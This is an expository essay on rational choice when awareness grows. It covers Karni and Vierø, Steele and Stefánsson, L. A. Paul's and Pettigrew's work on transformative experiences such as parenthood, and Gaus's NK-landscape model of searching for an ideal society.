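Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that rationality does not always require keeping the old proportions. In one example, your partner says she has to work late, and you see her going into your best friend's house. You become convinced that they are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to friendship than it did before, and this change is not irrational.

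Some invented numbers show how much of the rule survives. Suppose you first think there is an 80% chance of an affair and a 20% chance that they are just friends. When you hear about the party, you give it 50% and keep the old proportions for the rest:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Affair | 80% | 40% |
| Friends, no party | 20% | 10% |
| Friends planning a party | not considered | 50% |

An affair is still four times as likely as friendship without a party, but the total probability of friendship, with or without a party, has risen from 20% to 60%. The rule therefore holds for complete possibilities that exclude one another, like the states in Karni and Vierø's table, but not for broader claims such as "they are just friends". Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be sound within models like Karni and Vierø's, but they leave open whether it can fail even for complete possibilities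 when a discovery adds new ones.

They think the rule does fail when a discovery divides the old possibilities. Someone wonders whether the film at her local cinema will be a thriller or a comedy, and whether it will be in French or German. She then realises that the language might be easy or difficult. She expects easy language because the cinema's owner is simple-minded. She also associates easy language with thrillers, so she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller. Her old list already covered every film she now considers, so the rule would leave her confidence in a thriller unchanged.

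A defender of the rule could say that the person in the example is only correcting sloppy reasoning, because she knew all along what the owner was like. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she couldn't have drawn the conclusion before it occurred to her that language can be easy or difficult. Another defence divides the change into two steps. She first adds the new distinction and keeps her old proportions, and then revises her beliefs in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, since she has no new evidence to prompt the second step. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates two different stages. He argues that we need a theory of how a person's list of possibilities changes before we can say how her beliefs should extend to the new list.

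Medical discoveries often provide evidence of this kind. If a cholesterol medicine affects the sense of smell, doctors may conclude that it works differently from how they had thought, and revise their estimate of how often it succeeds. The patient then has no reason to keep treating success as one and a half times as likely as failure. A discovery can even rule out an old possibility, and Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the rule to allow for that. Keeping the old proportions is a reasonable default when a discovery gives no evidence about the old possibilities, and Steele and Stefánsson agree that the rule is useful for describing such cases.

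### Betting your life on a list

In *On Algebra Relativisation*, Chloé de Canson objects to the more basic practice of modelling a discovery by making the list of outcomes longer. If the patient's list contains only success and failure, their probabilities must add up to 1, so the patient is certain that one of them will happen. De Canson points out that the patient ought then to bet her life on it. That is absurd, because a person who can't think of a third result hasn't ruled one out.

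The objection applies to Karni and Vierø's earlier model, which has no catch-all. They concede in the later paper that decision-makers in the earlier model act as if their list were complete, no matter how often it has proved incomplete. The objection also applies to Steele and Stefánsson, who build a person's list from the possibilities she is aware of. In the nine-state model, the patient assigns a probability of 10% to states containing x, so she would turn the bet down.

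Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all such as "anything else" means anything to the person expected to have beliefs about it. They argue that to understand it, she would need some grasp of the whole range of possibilities, so that she could subtract the ones on her list. De Canson replies that people have such beliefs all the time. A newcomer to cinema may think tonight's film belongs to a genre she has never heard of, and many scientists believe that nobody has yet formulated the right theory of what they study.

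De Canson says that Steele and Stefánsson's later book accepts a catch-all for people who suspect that they have left something out. The patient suspects this, so both sides can give her an x. They still disagree about someone who has never considered whether she has left anything out. De Canson would give that person a catch-all too, unless the person believes that nothing else is possible. In that case, it would be rational from the person's own point of view to bet her life on it.

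Other philosophers have objected that nobody could have a principled probability for a catch-all. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, answers with the example of a wrapped book. The recipient can think only of novels and poetry, but she knows that the friend who gave it to her loves experimental literature. She can be fairly confident that the book is neither a novel nor poetry, but may find it much harder to say how likely it is to be a novel.

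Statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, in which biologists keep sampling animals and may come across an unknown species. Karni and Vierø cite a rule that goes back to Augustus De Morgan. After N observations that have revealed t kinds, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is

1/(N + t + 1)

If 97 patients have taken a medicine, and each result was either a success or a failure, the rule gives a 1/100 chance that the next patient will have some other result. Patients may not be similar enough for the rule to apply, but it at least bases the probability of a surprise on past results. Karni and Vierø note that it doesn't assign a utility to the surprise.

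### Why a master list doesn't work

Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini argue in a 1998 paper, which Karni and Vierø cite, that standard models that start with a list of every possible state exclude unawareness altogether. Their argument counts against using such a list and saying that the patient hasn't noticed some of the states, though that approach might seem simpler.

In such a model, a fact corresponds to the set of states in which it is true, and a person knows any fact that is true in every state. The argument also relies on some plausible assumptions about unawareness. Someone who is unaware of a possibility doesn't know about it, and doesn't know that she doesn't know. She is also unaware of her own unawareness. And she can never know that she is unaware of that possibility, because knowing this would make her aware of it.

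Now suppose the patient is unaware that the medicine could take away her sense of smell, and let F be the fact that she is unaware of this. She is unaware of F too, so she doesn't know F, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it. But nobody can know that she herself is unaware of a particular possibility, so "she doesn't know F" is true in every state on the master list. She knows whatever is true in every state, so she knows that she doesn't know F. This is a contradiction, so in the model she can't be unaware of anything.

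The obvious fix is to stop assuming that people know everything that is true in every state, since some of those truths involve ideas they have never had. Karni and Vierø avoid the problem by building the states from the actions and outcomes that the patient recognises, so the set of states changes when she makes a discovery. Having x on her list doesn't bring the contradiction back, because she can know that she is probably missing something without knowing of any particular thing that she is missing it.

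### From a point to a half circle

A discovery also changes the space in which we locate her preferences. With only success and failure on the list, the utility space has two points, apart from total indifference, and the patient is at the point for people who prefer success. Once loss of smell is on the list, the space is a circle. If she still prefers success to failure, her utilities for success, failure and loss of smell are

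(1, 0, t)

where t could be any number. The 1 and the 0 fix the scale, so each value of t represents different preferences.

To find where these preferences lie, we subtract the mean from the row and split the result into two arrows:

(½, −½, 0) + (t − ½) × (−⅓, −⅓, ⅔)

One arrow represents her old preference for success over failure, and the other depends on how much she values the new outcome. They are at right angles to each other. If θ is the angle between her combined arrow and the old one, comparing their lengths gives

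tan θ = (2t − 1)/√3

As t goes from very large negative numbers to very large positive ones, θ goes from −90° to 90°, so a single point in the old space becomes a half circle in the new one.

| Utility of losing her sense of smell (t) | Position on the half circle (θ) |
|---|---|
| −3 | −76° |
| 0, as bad as failure | −30° |
| 0.5, halfway between failure and success | 0° |
| 0.8 | 19° |
| 1, as good as success | 30° |
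| 3 | 71° |

The half circle excludes its two ends, because a person at either end cares only about the new outcome and is indifferent between success and failure. Unlike the exact angles, the half circle doesn't depend on convention.

Everyone on the half circle agrees about every choice that involves only success and failure, but they disagree about whether the new outcome is better than success, worse than failure or somewhere in between. The patient's old preferences are compatible with all these positions, so she could not have predicted from them where she would end up, even if she had known them completely.

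Giving x a utility in advance amounts to guessing a position on the half circle. When the patient set u(x) at −3, her guess was −76°. Once she learns that the side effect is losing her sense of smell, she may decide that low cholesterol without it is worth 0.8 to her, which puts her at 19°. The two values are consistent because −3 expressed her attitude to an outcome she couldn't describe. A guess can also be right on average and match none of the possible outcomes, as when the unknown effect is equally likely to be worth −7 or 1 and the average is −3.

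The two travellers' preferences over Paris, Rome and home were points on a circle. Adding Lisbon turns the circle into a sphere, and each point on the circle becomes a half circle that runs from one pole to the other, like a line of longitude. A traveller's longitude depends only on her preferences over the first three outcomes, and her latitude depends on how much she values Lisbon. Travellers at the poles care only about whether they go to Lisbon.

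The travellers were about 20° apart. If they both love Lisbon and give it a utility of 10, they are now less than 2° apart. If one gives it 10 and the other −10, they are about 171° apart. So two people's agreement about the known outcomes is a poor guide to how closely they will agree once the list is longer. Each further discovery also adds a dimension, so after two new outcomes an old point becomes half of an ordinary sphere.

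### When the old preferences don't stay put

The new preferences lie on the half circle only if the discovery doesn't change how the person ranks the old outcomes and lotteries over them. Karni and Vierø make this an axiom, which they call "invariant risk preferences". They report that an experiment by Wenjun Ma and Burkhard Schipper did not reject it. But Friederike Mengel and colleagues found that people's attitudes to risk changed after they dealt with a situation they knew only imperfectly. Ma and Schipper suspect that the people in Mengel's experiment still expected more surprises, so their choices may have reflected fear of the unknown instead of a new attitude to familiar risks. Some experiences also change what a person cares about, and her new preferences may then lie off the half circle.

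The old outcomes also have to keep their meaning. Suppose the doctors had counted any fall in cholesterol as a success. The successes then already included patients who lost their sense of smell, so the discovery splits an old outcome instead of adding a new one. When the patient preferred "success" to failure, she hadn't noticed that success covered both patients who kept their sense of smell and patients who lost it. She might now rank success with loss of smell below failure, without having changed her mind about anything she had properly considered.

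### Forgotten outcomes and overlooked causes

People often leave out outcomes they know about. Someone planning a journey may list the trains and the chance of arriving late, but forget that she might not arrive at all. Karni and Vierø connect this to Savage's "small worlds", the simplified pictures of the world that people use to make particular decisions. The traveller has considered only a few of the actions and outcomes she is aware of, and she may worry that she has missed something relevant. We can represent that worry with another catch-all, and calculate with it in the same way.

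But she may already have preferences over an outcome she has forgotten. If she has a settled view about being stranded overnight, her position on the half circle is fixed, and she can find it by remembering the outcome. Patients who had never imagined that a cholesterol medicine could affect their sense of smell had no such view to consult. The catch-all treats the two cases alike, although a checklist would help only the traveller.

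Other surprises involve no new outcome. In another of Karni and Vierø's examples, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. The doctors could describe yellow fever and knew how bad it was, but they didn't know that the bowls helped to cause it. When doctors later learned this, they had to change their beliefs about what the bowls would do, but their utility for yellow fever could stay the same.

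*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) builds a theory around mistakes like this one. It tells the story of a governor in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. He expected people to hunt the snakes, but some people bred cobras for the money. Many of the snakes escaped, and there were soon more cobras than before. In the paper's numerical version, the governor expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, so he introduces the bounty and gets −5. He had always been able to rank a plague of cobras, but he hadn't considered that people might breed them.

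The governor is certain of his picture of how the bounty works until the facts contradict it. Halpern and colleagues then consider someone who suspects that her picture is incomplete. For each action a, she has a probability ξ(a) that it will lead to something she can't explain, and she has one number, v*, for the value of learning something unforeseeable. The value of the action is

ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (its value if her picture is right)

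Suppose the governor had reasoned this way about a single year, with v* at −5 and no chance of a surprise unless he offered the bounty. If p is the chance that the bounty surprises him, its expected value is −5p − (1 − p), or −1 − 4p. That is worse than the −2 he would get without the bounty when p is above 25%, so he could have had good reason to drop the plan without thinking of cobra farms.

The number v* resembles the patient's u(x), but it covers the whole future after her picture of the world has proved wrong. It is her best guess at how good that future would be, counting any better decisions she could then make. So a surprise can be worth having even if the event itself is unpleasant.

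The paper's other example is an imaginary tribe that prays every morning because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun always rises after the prayers, so the tribe never sees evidence against its belief. It could discover the mistake only by skipping the prayers one morning. Members who suspected that their understanding of the world was incomplete might try this, but only if they valued learning something unforeseeable more than all the sunrises they expect from continuing to pray.

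## Becoming a parent, an outcome described before it can be valued

The patient couldn't value her medicine's side effect because nobody had described it to her. People thinking about having a child can ask friends and relatives what parenthood is like, but the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that they still can't tell what it would be worth to them until they have a child.

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) discusses people who decide whether to have a child by imagining life with a child of their own and life without one, then choosing whichever seems better. She takes this to be the ordinary modern way to decide. Her argument has two parts, one about what a person can know beforehand and one about how having a child may change that person.

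### Two arguments about one decision

A person doesn't need exact utilities to choose rationally. Paul accepts that a rough estimate is enough, but she argues that a prospective parent doesn't have even that:

1. To choose rationally, a person needs at least a rough value for each outcome that matters to her choice.
2. For someone who decides in the ordinary way, what it would be like to have a child of her own matters a great deal.
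3. She can't know what that is like until she has a child.
4. If she doesn't know what it is like, she can't give it even a rough value.
5. So if she decides in the ordinary way, her choice isn't rational, whether or not she has a child.

For the third step, Paul borrows a story from Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned all the physical facts about colour. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what red looks like. Paul adds that Mary couldn't have known in advance whether the sight would delight or terrify her. Paul calls an experience "epistemically transformative" if it teaches a person something she could not, in practice, have learned without it. Paul thinks having a first child is such an experience, and that looking after a niece is too different to be a substitute.

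Paul doesn't argue against having children, and she accepts that someone who wants an heir, or help on a farm, can choose on those grounds. But the experience of parenthood could be good or bad enough to outweigh everything else, so a person who cares what it will be like can't leave it out of the decision. Paul also accepts a consequence that she calls disturbing. If someone who can't have children grieves because she believes a child would have given her the best life, her grief isn't rational. Paul doesn't think this grief is wrong or blameworthy.

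Parenthood can also be "personally transformative", meaning that it changes what a person cares about. This leads to a separate argument:

1. What it is rational to choose depends on what the chooser prefers.
2. Having a child may change what she prefers.
3. If her earlier and later preferences favour different choices, she needs a reason to follow one set instead of the other.

This problem would remain even if she knew exactly what parenthood would be like.

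### The blank entry and the moving point

Suppose a woman is comparing three lives: one without children and with plenty of travel, one without children and with little travel, and one with a child. If she gives the first a utility of 1 and the second a utility of 0, her row is

(1, 0, t)

where t is the value of parenthood. If Paul is right, she has to leave that entry blank. The patient's row had the same form once she had heard about the loss of smell, so the woman's preferences between the two childless lives place her somewhere on the same half circle. Her list already includes parenthood, and only its value is missing.

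The entry could be blank because she doesn't know t, or because there isn't yet any t to know. Pettigrew explains why the difference matters in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018). On one view of decision theory, a choice is rational if it has the highest expected utility, however the person arrived at it. If t exists but she can't discover it, she might meet that standard by luck. Paul's argument then applies only to a stricter view, on which she must also reach her choice by good reasoning. If t doesn't exist, her options may have no expected utilities to compare, which is a problem for both views. Pettigrew thinks Paul's examples show only that people don't know their utilities. For instance, if utility is the pleasure a person would feel, it could be settled in advance even if she had no way to know it. Paul allows that a guess might turn out close to the actual value, but she thinks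 it would still have been irrational to rely on it.

A change of preferences moves the woman's point. Pettigrew, who had spent more than ten years trying to decide whether to adopt, noticed such a change in some of his friends after they had children. They liked their own friends as much as before, but came to value time with a child more. Suppose the woman assigns parenthood a utility of 0.4 now and would assign it 3 once she had a child. Her position on the half circle would move from about −7° to 71°. If having a child also made her prefer staying at home to travelling, the first two entries would swap and her new point would be off the half circle.

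With these numbers, she would endorse either choice afterwards. If she had a child, she would value that life at 3 and the life of travel at 1. If she didn't, she would still value travel at 1 and parenthood at 0.4. Pettigrew also describes a case in which the person would regret either choice. Cheragh has an idea for a novel that would meet her current literary standards, but writing it would raise her standards, and the book wouldn't meet the new ones. She would then regret having written it, but she would also regret not writing it if she decided against it.

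### What other parents can tell her

The woman could ask parents how much they value having children. Paul compares this to asking how Vegemite tastes, an example from David Lewis in which no description can tell you the taste if you have never eaten anything like it. But the woman only needs to know how much she would value parenthood to fill in the blank entry, and she might learn that without knowing what parenthood is like.

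One of Paul's own examples separates knowing what an experience is like from knowing its value. She says that a perfect duplicate of you who had a child probably couldn't tell you enough for you to know what it was like, but that you could use decision theory if the duplicate told you what values to assign. Step 4 of her argument is therefore true only if real parents are too unlike you for their reports to support even a rough estimate of those values. In the later *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) concedes that expert advice can supply the missing information about value, although it still can't teach anyone what the experience is like.

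Paul cites work by Ranae Evenson and Robin Simon in which no group of parents reported better emotional wellbeing than people without children. This held for parents whose children had left home, and across income, marital status, gender and education. A 2013 study by Katherine Nelson and colleagues found higher life satisfaction among fathers but not among mothers. Paul describes the evidence as mixed and controversial, but thinks that on balance it favours remaining childless.

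Paul divides parents into the lucky, who are better off than they would have been without children, and the unlucky, who are worse off. The evidence does not fully support this division, because no survey can observe how a parent would have fared without children. Surveys compare parents with other people, who may have differed from them before the parents had children.

An average also doesn't show which group is larger. In an example with invented numbers, Pettigrew supposes that 10% of parents value parenthood at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. If life without children is worth 0 to all of them, 70% are lucky. But the average is

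0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8

so a survey could find that parents are worse off on average even though most of them have gained. A person's utility may also depend on things that wellbeing surveys don't measure, such as whether she thinks raising a child is worthwhile.

Paul's main objection to following such statistics is that a person would have to ignore her own feelings. She imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one because of the averages. She also imagines Anne, who expects to be miserable as a mother but has a child because, in this case, the evidence points the other way. Both choices seem bizarre to Paul. But Sally's feelings may be evidence of how she would fare, in which case a good forecast should include them. Paul replies that nobody yet has enough evidence to make such individual predictions.

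Villiger's (2024) survey of the debate, also called *Transformative Experience*, reports some evidence in Sally's favour. A 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. Both kinds of prediction may still be poor, but the finding weakens the case for treating parenthood as uniquely hard to predict. Other critics grant that Mary couldn't imagine red, but think that prospective parents have had experiences similar enough to parenthood to give them a rough idea of it.

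In the 2019 paper, Paul adds that reports from parents come from people whom the experience has changed. She says that people seem happy after a frontal lobotomy, but that this isn't a good reason to have one. She makes the same point about a vampire in a dialogue by the psychologist Paul Bloom. Vampires love being vampires, but a human may still not want to become one. Similarly, if parents say that having a child is worth 3, this may be good evidence of what the woman would think later, but it doesn't show that she should adopt that value now, when she would give parenthood 0.4.

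### Putting probabilities on the blank entry

A person who doesn't know how much she would value parenthood can treat its value like any other uncertain fact. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that people can estimate the value of epistemically transformative experiences, and Pettigrew shows how the calculation would work. He splits "I become a parent" into several outcomes, such as "I become a parent and it is worth 3 to me". The value of each outcome is known by definition, so she only has to judge how likely each one is. With the percentages in Pettigrew's example, parenthood has an expected utility of −0.8, so she should remain childless if being childless is worth 0 to her. In the utility space, she has a probability for each position on the half circle instead of a single point.

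Paul considers a similar proposal in her 2015 paper. We could divide the outcome of trying Vegemite into "it tastes delicious" and "it tastes disgusting", but she says we still wouldn't know how delicious or how disgusting. Rules for choosing without probabilities don't help either. Maximin, for example, means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone who has eaten good and bad seafood can use this rule to choose between steak and an unfamiliar fish dish, but someone who has never tasted anything like Vegemite doesn't know how bad its worst outcome is.

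Pettigrew's numbers do include intensity, but the woman needs a source for them. If she asks two parents and both answer "10", they may not mean the same thing. She could ask them to compare parenthood with the two childless lives, which she has already valued at 1 and 0. But having a child may have changed how much the parents care about travel, so their scale may differ from hers.

Paul's other objection, from her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, is that choosing in this way would be inauthentic. A person who relied on statistics would face "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality" instead of making up her own mind. Pettigrew replies that someone who defers to the majority about what is right sets her own values aside, while someone who consults parents uses their experience as evidence of what her own values would be. This seems a good answer to the charge that the choice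 isn't really hers. But Paul also wants people to understand the life they are choosing, and knowing a probability doesn't provide that understanding.

The philosopher Sarah Moss objects that probabilities taken from group statistics don't amount to knowledge, which she thinks a rational decision requires. About 0.7% of people will die in the next year, but you don't know that Pettigrew has a 0.7% chance of dying, because the rate may be different for men, or for people of 35. Similarly, a woman who relies on figures for all parents overlooks a possible difference between mothers and fathers. Pettigrew thinks this standard is too high, and that a person may act on any probabilities her evidence justifies.

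But a small change in those probabilities can reverse the decision. If 20% of parents are at −12 instead of 30%, and 70% are at 3 instead of 60%, the expected utility rises from −0.8 to 0.7. The woman should now have a child if remaining childless is worth 0 to her. If her evidence is compatible with both sets of figures, the method permits either choice.

### Weighing her present and later selves

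Even if the woman knew parenthood was worth 0.4 to her now and would be worth 3 later, she would still have to decide which value to use. According to Villiger's survey, some of Paul's critics reply that standard decision theory already answers this, because people should act on their current preferences. One of Pettigrew's examples makes that answer less attractive. Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month for a trip to a theme park with frightening rides when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably won't enjoy it at ninety.

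Going only by her later preferences would be just as hard to accept. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. She would now much rather wait, but if she doesn't, she will probably love her child so much that she wouldn't exchange it for the healthy child she could have had. Her later approval doesn't seem to be a good reason to become pregnant now.

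Pettigrew proposes that a person should decide as if on behalf of a group made up of her past, present and future selves. She keeps her current beliefs about what will happen, but takes a weighted average of the selves' utilities. If we leave out the woman's past and give her later self a weight of w, the value of having a child is

0.4 × (1 − w) + 3 × w = 0.4 + 2.6w

If she stays childless and travels, her values don't change, so that life is worth 1 to both her present and later selves. She should therefore have a child if w is above about 0.23.

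The weights are meaningful only on a common scale, as with the couple choosing between law and music for their daughter. If the woman's later row on that scale were halved from (1, 0, 3) to (0.5, 0, 1.5), w would have to be above about 0.55. Pettigrew acknowledges that some philosophers doubt whether we can compare the utilities of one person's different selves, and he defends the comparison at length.

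He finds few rational limits on the weights themselves. He denies that a person must weight all her selves equally, because that could alienate her from her own decisions. He suggests giving more weight to the selves who share more with her, such as memories, beliefs and values. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued that such connections often matter more in ethics than whether two selves belong to the same person. Awkwardly, the more parenthood would change the woman's values, the less her values as a parent would count.

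In the 2019 paper, Paul takes a different approach to the same problem, without discussing Pettigrew's weights. She thinks a person should ask herself whether she wants to discover who she would become. Choosing to have a child means choosing to discover a new self and a new way of living, with no guarantee of happiness, while choosing not to means choosing to remain who she is. On this view, a woman who stays childless isn't necessarily failing to see what is good for her, even if she would have been happier as a mother.

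Paul's 2014 book contains an earlier version of this idea, which she illustrates with durian, a fruit that some people love and others hate. Someone who has never tried it can choose to taste it to discover what it is like, whether or not she enjoys it. Critics object that if the unknown experience could be good or bad enough to outweigh every other consideration, it could outweigh the value of discovery too. The value of discovery also gives little guidance to someone choosing between two transformative options, such as having a child and moving to a remote monastery. Pettigrew adds that considering only the value of discovery seems no better justified than considering only the aesthetic value of each outcome.

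### Possibilities that only parents have noticed

Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, agree with Paul that a prospective parent faces an unusual kind of ignorance, but they don't think it prevents a rational choice. In their view, she doesn't know which experience she will have, or even what all the possible experiences are, and she expects to become aware of more of them ("awareness growth").

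They distinguish two ways in which her awareness might grow. In "expansion", she discovers a further value of a property she already had in mind. She knew that parents get tired, for instance, but hadn't realised that one can be exhausted and still function fairly well. In "refinement", she discovers a new property. She might find that how sociable her child is affects how much she enjoys spending time with other people. Expansion adds a case to her list, while refinement divides existing cases, so "an easy baby" might become "an easy and sociable baby" and "an easy and shy baby".

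Steele and Stefánsson include a catch-all, like the patient's x, to allow for expansion. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the catch-all can affect the woman's choice.

| | An easy baby | A difficult baby | Something she hasn't thought of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Value of having a child | 2 | 1.2 | −3 |
| Value of remaining childless and travelling | 1 | 1 | 1 |

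She would prefer to have a child in both cases she can describe. But the expected utility of having a child is only 1.2 + 0.24 − 0.6 = 0.84, so she should remain childless.

The calculation doesn't show whether she has a good reason to value the catch-all at −3. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that she ask how she would value the outcome if she were more aware but otherwise the same. If she isn't sure, she should take an expectation:

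v(o) = P(v₁) × v₁(o) + P(v₂) × v₂(o) + …

Here o is an outcome, v is her present value function, and v₁, v₂ and so on are the value functions she might have once she is more aware. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that she would value the unforeseen outcome at −7 and a 40% chance that she would value it at 3, she should value it at −3 now.

The formula works only if she is sure that her awareness will grow and that nothing else about her will change. She must expect the probabilities of an easy baby, a difficult baby and a surprise to stay the same, and she must have no intrinsic preference about which values she ends up with. Her present and later values must also share a common scale.

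A prospective parent can base her estimates on people like her who have had children, and on how earlier surprises of a similar kind turned out. Someone who has changed careers several times, for example, may have found the surprises sometimes moderately good and sometimes moderately bad. Steele and Stefánsson prefer this to Karni and Vierø's approach, which gives the catch-all a value that reflects only a general attitude to the unknown. They think Paul's value of discovery has the same fault, because it reflects how she feels about surprises instead of how good the outcome would be.

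This account explains why the woman can have parenthood on her list and still be unable to value it properly. The entry "having a child" covers many different lives, and she can't yet list all the features that will matter to her. The account also explains why parents so often say nobody could have prepared them, even though they had plenty of information.

But a friend could have told her about both the strange tiredness and the importance of a sociable child. Her awareness would have grown before she had a baby, whereas Paul is concerned with what only experience can teach. Mary knows that she might see red, and may be able to list everything she might feel about it, but she doesn't know what red looks like. Steele and Stefánsson can treat that missing quality as a property she can't yet specify. Their main argument is that ordinary uncertainty and imprecise probabilities don't seem unusual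 enough to explain Paul's cases. That is a reason to look for another explanation, but it doesn't show that whatever a person can't imagine is missing from her list of possibilities.

The formula also leaves out much of what makes parenthood personally transformative, because it assumes that only her awareness changes. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she can defer only to later selves who would be more enlightened, and ignore any who would simply be different. To do that, she has to be able to tell them apart. Suppose she now prefers an evening with friends to an evening looking after a child, and expects to feel the opposite once the child is hers. She should take that later view into account now if she would hold it because she had learned how good such evenings are, but the formula gives her no reason to if having a child would simply have given her a new preference. Parents may not be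 able to tell her whether they learned something or just came to want something different.

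## The search for an ideal society among many arrangements

Political philosophers looking for an ideally just society face much the same problem as the negotiator with ten billion possible contracts. A philosopher may have a settled view of justice and be able to score any society whose workings she understood, but she still has to find the one that scores highest.

John Rawls held that a theory of the perfectly just society should guide reform. Amartya Sen disagreed, arguing that we can compare two reforms without such a theory, just as we can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing anything about the highest mountain in the world. A. John Simmons answered that a climber who always goes up may get stuck on a minor peak. Dufek and Mencl (2021), in *Na cestě k ideálu*, illustrate his point with a climber in Bohemia who can travel to Gerlach Peak in Slovakia (2,654 metres) or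 to Mont Blanc (4,810 metres). Mont Blanc is higher, but going there takes her further from Everest, and she may not have enough money left to reach Nepal.

The political philosopher Gerald Gaus turned this picture into a formal model in his book *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He used it to argue that an ideal society is usually a poor guide to reform.

### A score and a map

The model starts with a set of possible societies and a "perspective", which is one person's way of assessing them. *The Tyranny of a Metaphor* (Wiens 2017) sets out the parts of a perspective. The person chooses standards of justice, such as liberty and equality, and decides how much each one counts. She also chooses which features of a society matter by those standards. She then predicts how a society with those features would work and gives it a score. For example, to score a society that pays everyone equally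 and uses force to assign people to jobs, she would have to predict how much force this would take and how it would affect people's welfare.

She also judges how similar the societies are. A society with unregulated markets is more like one that combines markets with redistributive taxes than like one with central planning. From enough such comparisons, she can work out a distance between any two societies. The distance depends on their features, not their scores, so two societies can be close together even if one is much more just.

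Gaus thinks an ideal can guide reform only if a theory supplies both the scores and the distances. With the scores alone, a reformer could pick the better of two reforms, as Sen recommends, but she couldn't tell whether that reform would make her society more like the ideal.

### Eighty-one societies

In *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems* (2018), a reply to his critics, Gaus gives a small example that builds on a model by the social scientist Scott Page. A society has to make decisions about public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. It can leave each of these four domains to the market (M), a bureaucracy (B) or a democratic vote (D), so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible societies. With ten domains, there would be 59,049.

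A democratic socialist lives in BMMM, where a bureaucracy decides on public goods and markets handle everything else. Her ideal is DMDD, which keeps the market for private goods and puts everything else to a vote. The table lists five of the societies in the order she places them on her map.

| Society | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMBM | bureaucracy | market | bureaucracy | market | 60 |
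| BMMM (present) | bureaucracy | market | market | market | 50 |
| DMMM | vote | market | market | market | 40 |
| DMBM | vote | market | bureaucracy | market | unknown |
| DMDD (ideal) | vote | market | vote | vote | 100 |

The step towards the ideal is to vote on public goods. But markets still set incomes in DMMM, so some people are still very rich and might control the votes. She expects public goods to be provided less justly than they are now, and the score falls to 40. The alternative is to let a bureaucracy set incomes. That would give experts a great deal of power over the economy, which she regards as a move away from self-government, but it might distribute income more fairly. She scores BMBM at 60.

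She can therefore have a more just society now or one that is more like her ideal, but not both. Gaus calls this "The Choice". If she were sure of reaching 100, a temporary fall from 50 to 40 might be a small price. Suppose instead that the attempt succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves her society stuck at 40. If she can average the scores as if they were utilities, the attempt is better than settling for 60 only if

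100p + 40(1 − p) > 60

so p has to be above one third.

The conflict depends on her map as well as her scores. If we measure distance by counting the domains in which two societies differ, the present society (BMMM) and BMBM are equally far from the ideal (DMDD), since each differs from it in three. Moving to BMBM is a step away from the ideal only for someone who thinks that bureaucratic control of incomes leads away from democracy.

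### Why interdependence creates local peaks

The Choice arises because the effect of one institution depends on the others. Voting on public goods might raise the score in a society without great wealth, but it lowers the score in one where the rich can dominate the vote. To show how common such conflicts are, Gaus uses the NK model, which Stuart Kauffman developed to study how combinations of genes affect an organism's fitness.

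N is the number of parts, each either on or off. Every part contributes to the total score, and K is the number of other parts that affect its contribution. When K is 0, a part's contribution does not depend on the other parts.

In a small example with three parts and K = 0, each part contributes 20 when it is off and 30 when it is on. With K = 1, the parts form a ring, and each part's contribution also depends on the next part. A part contributes 30 if both are on, 20 if both are off, and 10 if they differ.

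| Parts switched on | Total score, K = 0 | Total score, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| One | 70 | 40 |
| Two | 80 | 50 |
| All three | 90 | 90 |

When K is 0, switching on any part raises the score by 10, so anyone who keeps making improvements reaches 90. When K is 1, someone who starts with everything off loses 20 by switching on any single part. This starting point is a "local optimum", or local peak, because no single change improves it. If she changes one part at a time, she must first accept a loss to reach the "global optimum", the best arrangement of all.

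Kauffman's model assigns the contributions at random. When K has its highest value, N − 1, every contribution depends on every part. Changing one part therefore replaces all the contributions, so each arrangement's score is unrelated to its neighbours' scores. An arrangement is a local peak if it scores higher than all N of its neighbours, which has a probability of 1/(N + 1). With ten parts there are 1,024 arrangements, so we should expect about 93 local peaks (1,024/11). With twenty parts, we should expect about 50,000.

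The same calculation works for Gaus's societies. Each of the 81 has eight neighbours that differ from it in one domain. If the scores were unrelated, about nine societies would be local peaks, or about 2,800 with ten domains, and only one of these peaks would be the ideal.

Between the two extremes, neighbours' scores are similar but not identical. For example, with ten parts and K = 4, changing one part alters about half of the contributions. Gaus argues that an ideal is useful for navigation only in this middle range. If K is 0, reformers can keep improving their society without knowing where the top is. If K is N − 1, being close to the ideal is no advantage, since even the ideal's neighbours have random scores.

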